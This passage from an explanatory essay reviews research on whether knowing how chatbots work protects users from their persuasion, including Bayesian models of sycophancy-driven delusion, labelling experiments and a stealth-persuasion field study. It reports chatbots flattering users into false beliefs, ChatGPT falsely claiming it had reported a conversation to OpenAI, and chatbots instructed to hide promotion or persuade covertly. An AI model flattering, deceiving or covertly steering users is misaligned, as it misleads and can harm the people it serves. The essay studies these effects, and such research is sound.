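Liao and Sundar studied checking directly in *Chat but Verify*. McVerry (2026) describes their experiment in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, an article for Penn State's news site. The researchers told 477 people they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person chose a sample question and received incorrect information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the more conversational versions of the assistant more credible, even when the information was blatantly wrong.

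Liao and Sundar think that a conversational style weakens the "negative machine heuristic", people's tendency to believe that machines lack human intuition and judgement. They also tested ways to restore suspicion. Participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, a verification button they had to click, one they could ignore, or nothing. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Nearly half of the participants verified the information when they had the option, and trust fell only among people who clicked. Some of them may have been more suspicious to begin with, so clicking may not fully explain the drop.

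The experiment varied the chatbot's style and the verification tool, not what people knew about AI, so it doesn't show that knowledge gives people a false sense of security. It does show that more than half of people may not check a chatbot's health advice even when they have a button for doing so, which means overconfidence could easily do harm. It also gives some support to the case for understanding. If people are more careful when they think of the chatbot as a machine without human judgement, a lesson that keeps them thinking of it that way might protect them.

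### Telling the arguments apart

Any of these arguments could explain why a lesson on language models fails to reduce persuasion. But they make different predictions about other experiments.

| Experiment | If reactions are automatic | If content does the persuading | If knowledge creates false security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach people how models are trained, then let a chatbot argue with them | Little protection, unless a reminder appears while they read | Little protection, unless they also learn that the claims are selective | No protection, or more persuasion than before |
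| Give the same lesson, then let a chatbot flatter them | Little protection | Possible protection, since praise contains few facts | More confidence that the praise is deserved |
| Make the chatbot supply fewer facts but keep its friendly tone | Most of the influence remains | Most of the influence disappears | No clear prediction |
| Compare experts on AI with experts on the topic | AI experts are about as susceptible as anyone | Topic experts resist better | AI experts overrate their resistance and check less |

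When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over coached debaters. This result fits the content argument best. But their chatbots were arguing about policy, and a chatbot that calls a business plan brilliant may not need any facts to persuade. The automatic-reaction argument applies more to the bakery owner than to a voter arguing with a campaign's chatbot.

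Researchers could test for false security by asking people how much they think the chatbot changed their views and comparing the answers with the measured change. Most people might underestimate the change, whether or not they had taken a lesson on how language models work. If lessons create false security, people who had taken one would underestimate it by more.

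## Why a fully informed, rational user can still be misled

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi in May 2025 and came to believe he had discovered mathematics that could break encryption. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that both men eventually suspected their chatbots were flattering them but carried on anyway.

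Brooks had doubts from early on. He recalls in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) that when he told ChatGPT he hadn't graduated from high school, it replied that this gave him a unique perspective. He later warned government authorities in the US and Canada about threats that didn't exist. The conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

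Automatic reactions or overconfidence might explain why suspicion didn't protect people. Chandra and colleagues asked whether a user without these weaknesses could still be misled. They built a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user who talks to a flattering chatbot. In the model, she sometimes becomes almost certain of something false, even when she knows the chatbot may be flattering her.

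### One round of conversation

The model concerns a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe (the true answer) or dangerous (the false one). The user starts at 50% and hears about the question only from the bot. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. She voices each answer as often as she believes it, so someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so in 70% of rounds.
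2. The bot draws two facts that bear on the question, such as the day's headlines. Each fact favours the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false answer with probability 2/5.
3. The bot picks a reply. An impartial bot reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic bot gives whichever reply will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, whether or not it is true.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule. She multiplies her odds by how much more likely the reply would be if vaccines were dangerous than if they were safe:

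$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{safe})}$$

The sycophancy rate is the probability that the bot replies sycophantically in each round rather than impartially. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier measurements of very roughly 50–70% for real chatbots. The bot has no goal of convincing the user of either answer. If she ends up certain that vaccines are dangerous, it is because the replies followed her own statements.

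A naive user assumes the bot is impartial, while an informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies but not how often the bot is sycophantic. She starts out treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and estimates the actual rate during the conversation, without needing to know how developers trained the bot. Chandra and colleagues also studied a "factual" bot, which never invents anything and flatters only by picking whichever of two true facts suits her better. It represents a chatbot that looks things up and cites its sources, but that developers still trained to win approval.

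### One conversation, read in two ways

A naive user multiplies her odds by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5, when she hears a fact that supports her view, and divides them by 1.5 when she hears one against it. If she starts at even odds and hears 12 more facts for her view than against it, her odds reach 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, which is just over 99% confidence.

Suppose the factual bot flatters in every round and the user keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous. The bot can support her unless both facts favour safety, which happens with probability (3/5)², or 36%. She therefore hears a supporting fact in 64% of rounds, although only 40% of the facts support her. If vaccines really were dangerous, the same bot would support her in 84% of rounds. An informed user can take both figures into account when she weighs what the bot tells her.

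| | Bot reports a fact for her view | Bot reports a fact against it |
|---|---|---|
| How often this happens (vaccines are safe) | 64% | 36% |
| How often it would happen if vaccines were dangerous | 84% | 16% |
| Naive user multiplies her odds by | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Informed user multiplies her odds by | 1.31 | 0.44 |

In a typical hundred rounds, a user who suspects vaccines are dangerous hears 64 facts for her view and 36 against. From these same facts, a naive user concludes that the odds are about 85,000 to 1 that vaccines are dangerous, while an informed user concludes that they are about 130,000 to 1 that vaccines are safe.

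The informed user gives a supporting fact less weight because a flatterer can usually find one. She gives an opposing fact more weight because this bot reports one only when it has nothing better, so she can infer that both facts were against her. This second adjustment is easy to forget. If she correctly discounts supporting facts to 1.31 but treats opposing facts in the ordinary way, at 0.67, she still drifts towards the false view, though much more slowly. After a hundred typical rounds, her odds are about 17 to 1 that vaccines are dangerous. Advice to discount a chatbot's agreement would not prevent this unless she discounted it much more heavily.

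In the full model, the user states each view with a probability equal to her confidence in it, so she sometimes says that vaccines are safe, and the factual bot supports that too. With the paper's numbers, a naive user's belief tends to drift towards the false view once she is about 71% sure of it. If she starts at even odds, three more facts for the false view than against it are enough to take her past that point, so an early run of misleading facts can determine how the rest of the conversation goes.

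### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 sycophancy rates. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

Some failures happen even with an impartial bot, because the facts can mislead by chance. For a naive user, the probability that facts pointing to the wrong answer ever outnumber those pointing to the right one by 12 is (2/3)¹², or about 1 in 130. The probability of this happening within 100 rounds is slightly lower.

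When the bot can invent facts, the share of naive users who become convinced of the wrong answer rises with how often the bot flatters them. That share is already clearly above the baseline for an impartial bot when the bot flatters in 10% of rounds. It reaches 50% when the bot always flatters, because nothing the bot says then depends on the truth.

Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that invents facts at random, regardless of what the user says. It misled naive users less often than the flattering bot did at every sycophancy rate above zero. Random errors partly cancel out, but flattery pushes the user further in whatever direction she has already moved.

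The factual bot misled naive users less often, but its failure rate was also above the baseline at sycophancy rates of 10% or more. Stopping a chatbot from making things up would therefore reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

Knowledge also helped, making the informed user's failure rates much lower at every sycophancy rate. With the inventing bot, they were still significantly above the baseline when the bot flattered in 10–50% of rounds. They fell when it flattered in 60% or more, because frequent flattery is easy to notice. The informed user then ignores most of what the bot says and her belief stays near 50%, so she avoids the false belief but doesn't learn the true one. When the bot flatters less often, she learns to use what it says and on average moves towards the truth.

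With the factual bot, the informed user's failures increased with the sycophancy rate and were significantly above the baseline at rates of 20% and above. The factual bot misled her more often than the inventing bot. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because she finds selection among true facts harder to detect than invention. A short calculation supports this. When she is undecided and voices either view equally often, an impartial bot agrees with her in 50% of rounds, a fully sycophantic factual bot in 74%, and a fully sycophantic inventing bot in 100%.

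### Why knowing about flattery doesn't settle the matter

An informed user can explain a chatbot's frequent agreement as flattery or as a sign that she is right. The replies often fit both explanations about equally well.

Suppose again that she says vaccines are dangerous. An impartial bot would support her in 60% of rounds if she were right, and so would a bot that invents flattering facts a third of the time if she were wrong. She can't tell these cases apart by counting how often the bot agrees with that statement. A factual bot reaches the same 60% at a much higher sycophancy rate, about 83%. This probably explains why an inventing bot is most dangerous when it flatters moderately, while a factual bot becomes more dangerous the more it flatters.

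She could tell the cases apart by stating the opposite view, that vaccines are safe. An impartial bot would support that claim in only 40% of rounds if vaccines were dangerous, while a bot that flatters a third of the time would support it in 73% if they were safe. But in the model, a user who is 90% sure that vaccines are dangerous says they are safe in only one round out of ten, so she seldom gets the evidence that would reveal the flattery.

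Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper bound on how robust people can be, which seems too strong. Their user reasons perfectly from the replies but makes no effort to choose informative questions. A less perfect reasoner who regularly argued the other side, as in Germani and Spitale's exercise with leading and balanced prompts, could do better.

### How often an informed user can fail

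The informed user can still be misled, but the model implies a limit on how often, which Chandra and colleagues don't state. If she starts out thinking a claim is equally likely to be true or false, knows how the bot chooses its replies, and meets bots whose sycophancy rates vary as she expects, she will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most one of every 99 conversations on average, however long they last.

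The reason is that a falsehood's odds, as she calculates them, behave like a gambler's money in a fair game. In the example above, her odds are multiplied by 1.31 in 64% of rounds and by 0.44 in 36%. On average, then, they are multiplied by

$$0.64 \times 1.3125 + 0.36 \times 0.444 = 0.84 + 0.16 = 1$$

For the naive user who hears the same replies, the odds in favour of the falsehood grow by an average of 20% a round, because the average multiplier is 0.64 × 1.5 + 0.36 × 0.667, or 1.2.

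Jean Ville, a French mathematician, showed in 1939 how rarely anyone gets rich in a fair game. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the simplest case: in a series of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling your money is at most a half. The chance of ever multiplying it by 99 is at most 1 in 99. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves that the odds against a true hypothesis behave like such a game, so

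$$P(\text{odds of the falsehood ever reach } 99) \le \frac{\text{starting odds}}{99}$$

Knowing the bot's strategy protects a user less if she begins with a false belief. For example, someone who is 80% sure that vaccines are dangerous has starting odds of 4 to 1, and her limit is about 4%.

According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville's limit is usually close to what happens in practice. For a naive user with an impartial bot, the limit is also 1 in 99, and the actual figure in an endless conversation is about 1 in 130. So an informed user talking to bots of unknown sycophancy is, on average, hardly worse off than a naive user talking to impartial ones.

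The limit is an average over all the sycophancy rates the user thought possible beforehand, so it can fail for a particular rate. If all of the informed user's failures happened within one tenth of the range, her failure rate there could be as high as 10%. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) applies Ville's inequality to a similar problem in software testing, and its limit is the same kind of average. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) reports simulations of a related problem. When a reasoner stopped as soon as the odds looked good enough, those odds overstated the truth for particular values of the unknown quantity. If most real chatbots flattered at the rates that deceive informed users best, a user who considered every rate equally likely would have less protection than the limit suggests.

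Even so, the model offers much more support than the paper's title might suggest for the claim that understanding protects people. A naive user who talks to a fully sycophantic inventing bot fails half the time, while an informed user fails at most about 1% of the time on average. Chandra and colleagues emphasise the failures that remain, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people." If enough people use chatbots, many can still end up deluded even if knowledge protects nearly everyone who has it.

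### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user to a judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A prosecutor wants convictions, and a rational judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Both know that 30 defendants in every 100 are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result. The judge knows how the investigation works and what it is for.

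Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge then sees 60 incriminated defendants, knows that half of them are guilty, and convicts them all. She convicts 60 people in every 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

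The judge reasons correctly. Her average estimate of guilt is the same after the investigation as before it, because 60 defendants at 50% and 40 at zero average 30%. The prosecutor can't change that average, but can spread her estimates so that as many as possible are just above the point at which she convicts.

The result depends on how sure the judge needs to be. If she convicts only when she is at least 99% sure of guilt, the prosecutor can get at most 30 ÷ 0.99, or 30.3, convictions per 100 defendants, which is hardly more than the 30 he would get by telling the whole truth. About 1 in 231 innocent defendants then goes to prison. Ville's limit also gives 1 in 231 for someone who starts at odds of 30 to 70, because both results rest on the rule that a rational person can't expect evidence to move her in a particular direction.

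So knowing the strategy protects people well against becoming nearly certain of a falsehood, but much less against becoming slightly more confident in one. The bakery owner might sign a lease when she is only 60% sure that her plan will work. If she starts at even odds and the plan is bad, her chance of reaching 60% can be as high as two in three. Honest evidence can also bring her to 60% by bad luck, so flattery isn't necessarily to blame.

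The comparison with Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor isn't exact. The prosecutor wants a particular verdict, while the bot supports whatever the user last said. The judge can see how the investigation works, but the chatbot user has to guess how sycophantic the bot is. The prosecutor also can't hide a result, whereas the factual bot leaves out a fact in every round.

### What the ideal user has and real users lack

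The informed user considered here has accurate knowledge and applies it perfectly to every reply. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had unusually good knowledge but found it hard to rely on. In Brooks's transcripts, he saw ChatGPT repeatedly claim that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review. Adler had worked there for four years and understood that it couldn't do this. But he told Nolan that the claims were so insistent that he wondered whether the company had added the ability since he left. He contacted OpenAI to ask, and it had not added it.

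Adler's doubt was reasonable, since companies do add abilities to chatbots. A source outside the conversation settled the question. Brooks's case was similar. He began to doubt when nobody answered his warnings, and he stopped believing ChatGPT's claims after he put them to Google's Gemini and eventually got the answer that they were impossible.

Chandra and colleagues leave such sources out of their model. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) builds on their work with a different model, in which a user's biases and liking for flattery can keep her believing either the truth or a delusion. In that model, outside evidence can return her to the truth if it is authentic and strong enough to overcome the feedback between her and the chatbot. This fits Brooks's story, though we can't tell from one case how often outside evidence works. A second chatbot might well have agreed with him too.

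### Flattery as a biased sample

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) also starts with a rational user, but describes flattery as a sampling problem. The user has some initial evidence and a set of possible explanations. She tells the chatbot which explanation she has in mind, and it generates an example that would be typical if that explanation were true. She mistakes this for an independent example from the real world and becomes more confident in that explanation.

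Batista and Griffiths prove that if users pick explanations in proportion to their beliefs, their average belief stays the same however many examples they see, though individual users' beliefs do change. Suppose 100 bakery owners are each 70% sure that their kind of bakery will succeed. If they talk to such a chatbot for long enough, about 70 will become certain of success and about 30 certain of failure. The split would be the same whichever group is right, because none of the examples came from real bakeries.

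This user is naive, and knowledge would protect her completely. If she knew that the chatbot made up each example to fit what she had just said, she would learn nothing about bakeries from the examples and could ignore them. Someone who talks to the factual bot is harder to protect, because they have to correctly weigh the real information in its replies.

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed a rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and received another sequence from GPT-5.1. The researchers randomly assigned participants to versions of GPT-5.1 that chose the sequences differently.

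| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In the first three versions, the researchers had the AI give only sequences that obeyed the true rule, so it could mislead people without saying anything false. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8-10-12 and become more confident. Ordinary GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as an AI told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used ordinary GPT-5.1, and most of the people who saw random sequences but didn't find the rule at least learned that their guess was probably wrong.

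The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and contradicting versions could be due to chance. More people also dropped out of the random version, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming version. If the dropouts were mostly people who were stuck, the random version would look better than it was, though probably not five times better.

In a fifth version, the researchers told the AI to praise participants enthusiastically but gave it no instructions for choosing sequences. About 12% of those participants found the rule, no worse than with ordinary GPT-5.1. The praise may have done less harm than the choice of examples. If so, a user who has learned to watch for compliments might miss the more misleading part of flattery.

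Nobody told participants how the AI chose its sequences, so they were in the position of the naive user. An informed participant who knew that the AI was trying to fit her guess of "numbers that go up by two" could have asked why it offered 8-10-12 and never 7-9-11.

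## Does it help to know that the speaker is an AI?

The most basic thing a user can know about a chatbot is that it is an AI. The bakery owner knows this because she opened the app herself. To test whether this knowledge protects her, researchers need a comparison group that lacks it. They usually have a language model write the text, tell some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person, and compare how much each group's views change. This also tests whether chatbots' influence depends partly on how people picture them, which is an assumption behind the case for understanding.

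### Labels on written arguments

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read an argument for one of four policies, on geoengineering, drug importation, pay for college athletes or the liability of social media platforms. The researchers wanted issues on which few people have firm views, so that the arguments could change people's minds. GPT-4o wrote the arguments, and the researchers corrected its factual errors by hand. They told a random third of participants that the text came from an expert AI model and another third that it came from a human policy expert. The rest saw no label.

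Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. With the AI label, it rose about 1 point less than with the human label and 0.1 points more than with no label. Chance could easily explain both differences. The labels also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the argument was or whether they would share it.

This wasn't because people ignored or disbelieved the labels. Afterwards, 94.6% of the AI-label group said an AI had written the text, and 89.3% of the human-label group said a person had. Among people who saw no label, 39% thought the author was human, 31% thought it was an AI, and the rest weren't sure.

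Gallegos and colleagues point out that the comparison between the AI label and no label matters most for policy, because human writing would normally carry no label. The plausible range for the AI label's effect, relative to no label, is from a 1.7-point reduction in persuasion to a 2.0-point increase. So the label could have removed up to 18% of the arguments' effect undetected, but it very probably didn't remove half. The study had no control group, but this doesn't affect the comparison between labels.

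People with more experience of AI tools and people who already knew about the policy reacted to the labels much like everyone else. Older participants were the exception, responding about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one. That difference was only just statistically significant, and age was one of five characteristics the researchers examined.

The AI label also described the AI as an expert, which may have offset any distrust, so a message labeled only "written by AI" might be less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues recruited their participants in July 2024 from Prolific, where people see a lot of AI-written text, so the results may not apply to people who rarely see it.

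Labels do seem to matter for pictures. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, people who saw a post with an AI-generated image believed the claim it implied less when the post was labeled than when it wasn't, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense, because a picture of a flood is evidence of a flood only if it is a real photograph, while an argument for paying college athletes is about as good as its reasons, whoever wrote it. So people who give an argument the same weight after learning that an AI wrote it aren't necessarily being careless.

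People may be careless if an argument depends on facts they can't check. But Gallegos and colleagues removed the factual errors, so their study couldn't test whether an AI label helps people resist false claims.

### Labels on a conversation partner

People might react more strongly to a label when they are talking to the AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", which many took to mean a person. They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like tone.

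Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Neither the label nor the tone made a detectable difference. Boissin and colleagues calculated that the data favoured a model without these factors by more than 500,000 to 1. That ratio is a comparison with a model that had six extra terms, including every interaction between label, tone and type of belief, so the evidence against an effect of the label alone is weaker.

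The deception also only partly worked. In the expert group, 45% wrote comments showing that they thought their partner was human, 21% suspected an AI, and 34% wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

Boissin and colleagues conclude that the chatbot persuades through facts and evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) supports this, finding that larger falls in conspiracy belief were associated with factual argument and not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. If the chatbot does persuade through facts, people would react the same way to a human who could produce the same facts as quickly.

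A later experiment had a different result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited British and American participants with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and had Claude Sonnet 4 debate each of them about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when participants thought they were talking to an AI and about 13 when they thought they were talking to a person. Ballot and colleagues had expected people to be more open to an AI, because nobody loses face by admitting a mistake to a machine.

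Participants rated the supposed AI as less neutral than the supposed human and more inclined to force its opinion on them. People who saw their partner as neutral also changed their minds more, which may explain why the supposed AI was less persuasive. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so losing an argument could have made them think worse of the AI. The supposed humans were presented as a communication student, a journalist and a social worker in training, who may have seemed especially impartial.

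The way Ballot and colleagues handled suspicious participants could also explain much of the difference. They excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, about a third of the human-label group, but excluded nobody from the AI-label group for a similar reason. If those 87 had stayed in the analysis and hadn't changed their minds at all, the average fall under the human label would have been just under 9 points, less than 2 points larger than under the AI label. This is an extreme assumption, but people who distrust what researchers tell them may well distrust a debating partner too. Boissin and colleagues kept suspicious participants in their main analysis.

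If the difference is real, telling people that Claude was an AI made them keep more of their belief in the conspiracy theories it was arguing against, which counts against disclosure as protection. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a similar result from Ji and Zhang, who found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it. In both cases the label made people resist good information. Neither experiment included false claims, so neither could test whether the label helps people tell true claims from false ones.

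### When people don't argue back

Geoff Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, found that believing the speaker is an AI can make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) summarises experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. It argued against whatever opinion the participant had given at the start.

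People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and ended up more persuaded. They used fewer words like "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own view. Tomaino argues that people defend a position partly in the hope of changing the other person's mind, and see little point in trying this on a machine. Participants in pilot studies described an AI's position as hard-coded, or said that it couldn't really hold an opinion. Arguing for a view strengthens it, because people have to come up with reasons to support it.

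When Tomaino told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it, they argued more and the AI's advantage over the supposed human shrank. When they could only read a message, without replying, the AI had no advantage.

This is some of the more encouraging evidence that understanding language models helps, even though disclosing that the speaker was an AI backfired. Participants thought that a chatbot's position is fixed, which is often wrong. A user who knows that developers train chatbots on human approval has reason to expect a chatbot to give way if she pushes back. If that leads her to argue with it, she may be harder to persuade.

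But arguing back strengthens her opinion whether or not it is right, and it is no use against a chatbot that agrees with her.

### Comfort from a machine

The label has a more consistent effect when people want sympathy. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who the recipient thought wrote it. Messages from an AI made people feel more heard than messages from humans. But recipients felt less heard when they learned that a message came from an AI, according to USC Marshall, the researchers' business school.

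The two effects can cancel out. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people who received accurately labelled messages felt equally heard by AI and by humans. In an experiment from *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, an AI wrote every reply and the researchers assigned the labels at random. People rated replies labelled as human as more empathetic, but less so the more they suspected that the human had used AI to edit them.

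Sympathy is valuable partly because somebody has taken the trouble to think about you, so people lose something real when they learn that nobody did, but a fact about rents is just as useful when it comes from a machine.

These findings are about perception rather than influence. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* also measured perception. People rated the same advice as more empathetic (d = 0.27) and more reliable (d = 0.28) when it was labeled as human than when it was labeled as AI.

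### Why the results differ

| Study | What participants did | Effect of thinking the source was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Read an argument for a policy | No detectable change in persuasion |
| *Labeling AI-generated media online* | Saw a post with an AI-generated image | Less belief in the implied claim |
| Boissin and colleagues | Debated a conspiracy theory or another doubtful belief | No detectable change in persuasion |
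| Ballot and colleagues | Debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory | Less persuasion |
| Tomaino | Debated a matter of opinion | More persuasion |
| Yin, Jia and Wakslak | Received a message that might make them feel heard | Felt less heard |

Tomaino's results suggest that the format matters, since the AI's advantage appeared only when people could reply. This fits with the findings of Gallegos and colleagues, whose participants only read a text. But Boissin and colleagues let people reply and still found no difference. They also found no difference in people's use of words that connect arguments. Ballot and colleagues asked people how much they had argued in their heads, and the answers were, if anything, slightly higher for the AI.

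Older research doesn't support a simple rule about format either. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. Overall, AI and human communicators changed attitudes and behaviour about equally. AI had more effect on behaviour than humans did in one-way communication such as newscasts, but not in two-way chats, which is roughly the reverse of Tomaino's pattern. Because the meta-analysis dates from 2023, most of its evidence must come from systems much weaker than today's.

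The difference between fact and opinion seems more promising. No statistic can settle whether morning exercise is better, so a lot depends on the reasons people come up with for themselves, and they come up with fewer when they don't argue. Someone who defends a conspiracy theory against a chatbot soon runs into facts they can't answer, so how hard they argue may matter less.

This wouldn't explain why Ballot and colleagues found a difference where Boissin and colleagues didn't. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about the source when their health is at stake, and that people had become warier of AI by the time of the later study. Both explanations are plausible, but the exclusions could also account for the difference. An experiment that used both COVID-19 and, say, the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and excluded people by the same rules, would help separate these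 explanations.

None of these experiments closely matches the bakery owner's situation, because nobody had the AI praise people's own work.

### Open and hidden persuasion

A field experiment from November 2026 might seem to show that honesty about AI makes matters worse. For Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used a chatbot that the researchers had built to resemble ChatGPT. After four weeks of getting used to it, they entered one of three groups:

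- In the stealth group, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- In the overt group, people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation, as part of a survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.
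- In the control group, people used the ordinary chatbot and then chatted about autumn.

One overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for eight weeks of stealth persuasion. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those effects would have corresponded to about 21 and 1 percentage points.

Everybody in the experiment knew that they were using a chatbot and that they were in a study in which they might meet persuasive information. The stealth and overt groups differed in how the chatbot argued, not in whether anyone had told them that it was an AI. The experiment therefore doesn't show that disclosure increases persuasion.

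The groups did differ in how much persuasion they received. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, chose a subject that could come up in many contexts, and after five weeks added economics news and conversation starters to create more openings. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. When it did come up, the sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

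Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received a stealth argument was about 0.068 standard deviations. That is still far below 0.36, so the rarity of stealth arguments can't fully explain the difference. Timing probably matters too. The overt group answered the questions immediately after their conversation, while people in the stealth group might have seen their last argument weeks before. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those who received an argument was 0.14, although the researchers warn against treating this comparison as causal.

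Argument length could plausibly explain much of the rest. If persuasion were proportional to the number of words, 54 words would have about a quarter of the effect of 212, or roughly 0.09 standard deviations. The calculation is crude, and there is some evidence against it. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many stealth arguments as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Perhaps passing remarks don't add up the way a sustained argument does.

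A smaller experiment within the study also suggests that persuasion is more effective when the conversation focuses on the subject. During the third week, before the main treatment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Some used a version instructed to present social media favourably, and others used a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as eight weeks of stealth persuasion on basic income, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. The instruction resembled the stealth one, but these conversations were about the subject from the start. The topics differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

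The stealth group was 0.13 standard deviations more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. People in the overt conversation were 1.55 standard deviations more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them than people in the chat about autumn, but it still persuaded them.

A fair test of disclosure would keep the conversation the same and vary only what people know. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) comes closer to this with a shopping task in which participants choose an e-book from a real catalogue with a chatbot's help. In one condition, the researchers warn participants that the chatbot will promote some products, and those products carry a "Sponsored" label. In another, they instruct the chatbot to hide that it is promoting products. Participants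 in both conditions have the same task and about the same reason to listen, but the chatbot's behaviour still differs.

### Laws that rely on disclosure

Lawmakers have often treated disclosure as a safeguard. Gallegos and colleagues note that two American bills from 2023, the AI Labeling Act in the Senate and the AI Disclosure Act in the House, proposed labels for AI-generated content. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break.

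The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers both disclosure and literacy. Article 50 requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It also requires a label on AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign that checks its AI-written leaflets and takes responsibility for them could therefore leave the label off. Article 4 required companies that provide or use AI to make sure their staff understood it well enough. The bakery owner's employees might have received some training under that rule if she used AI in her business in Europe, but it did not require her chatbot's developer to teach her anything.

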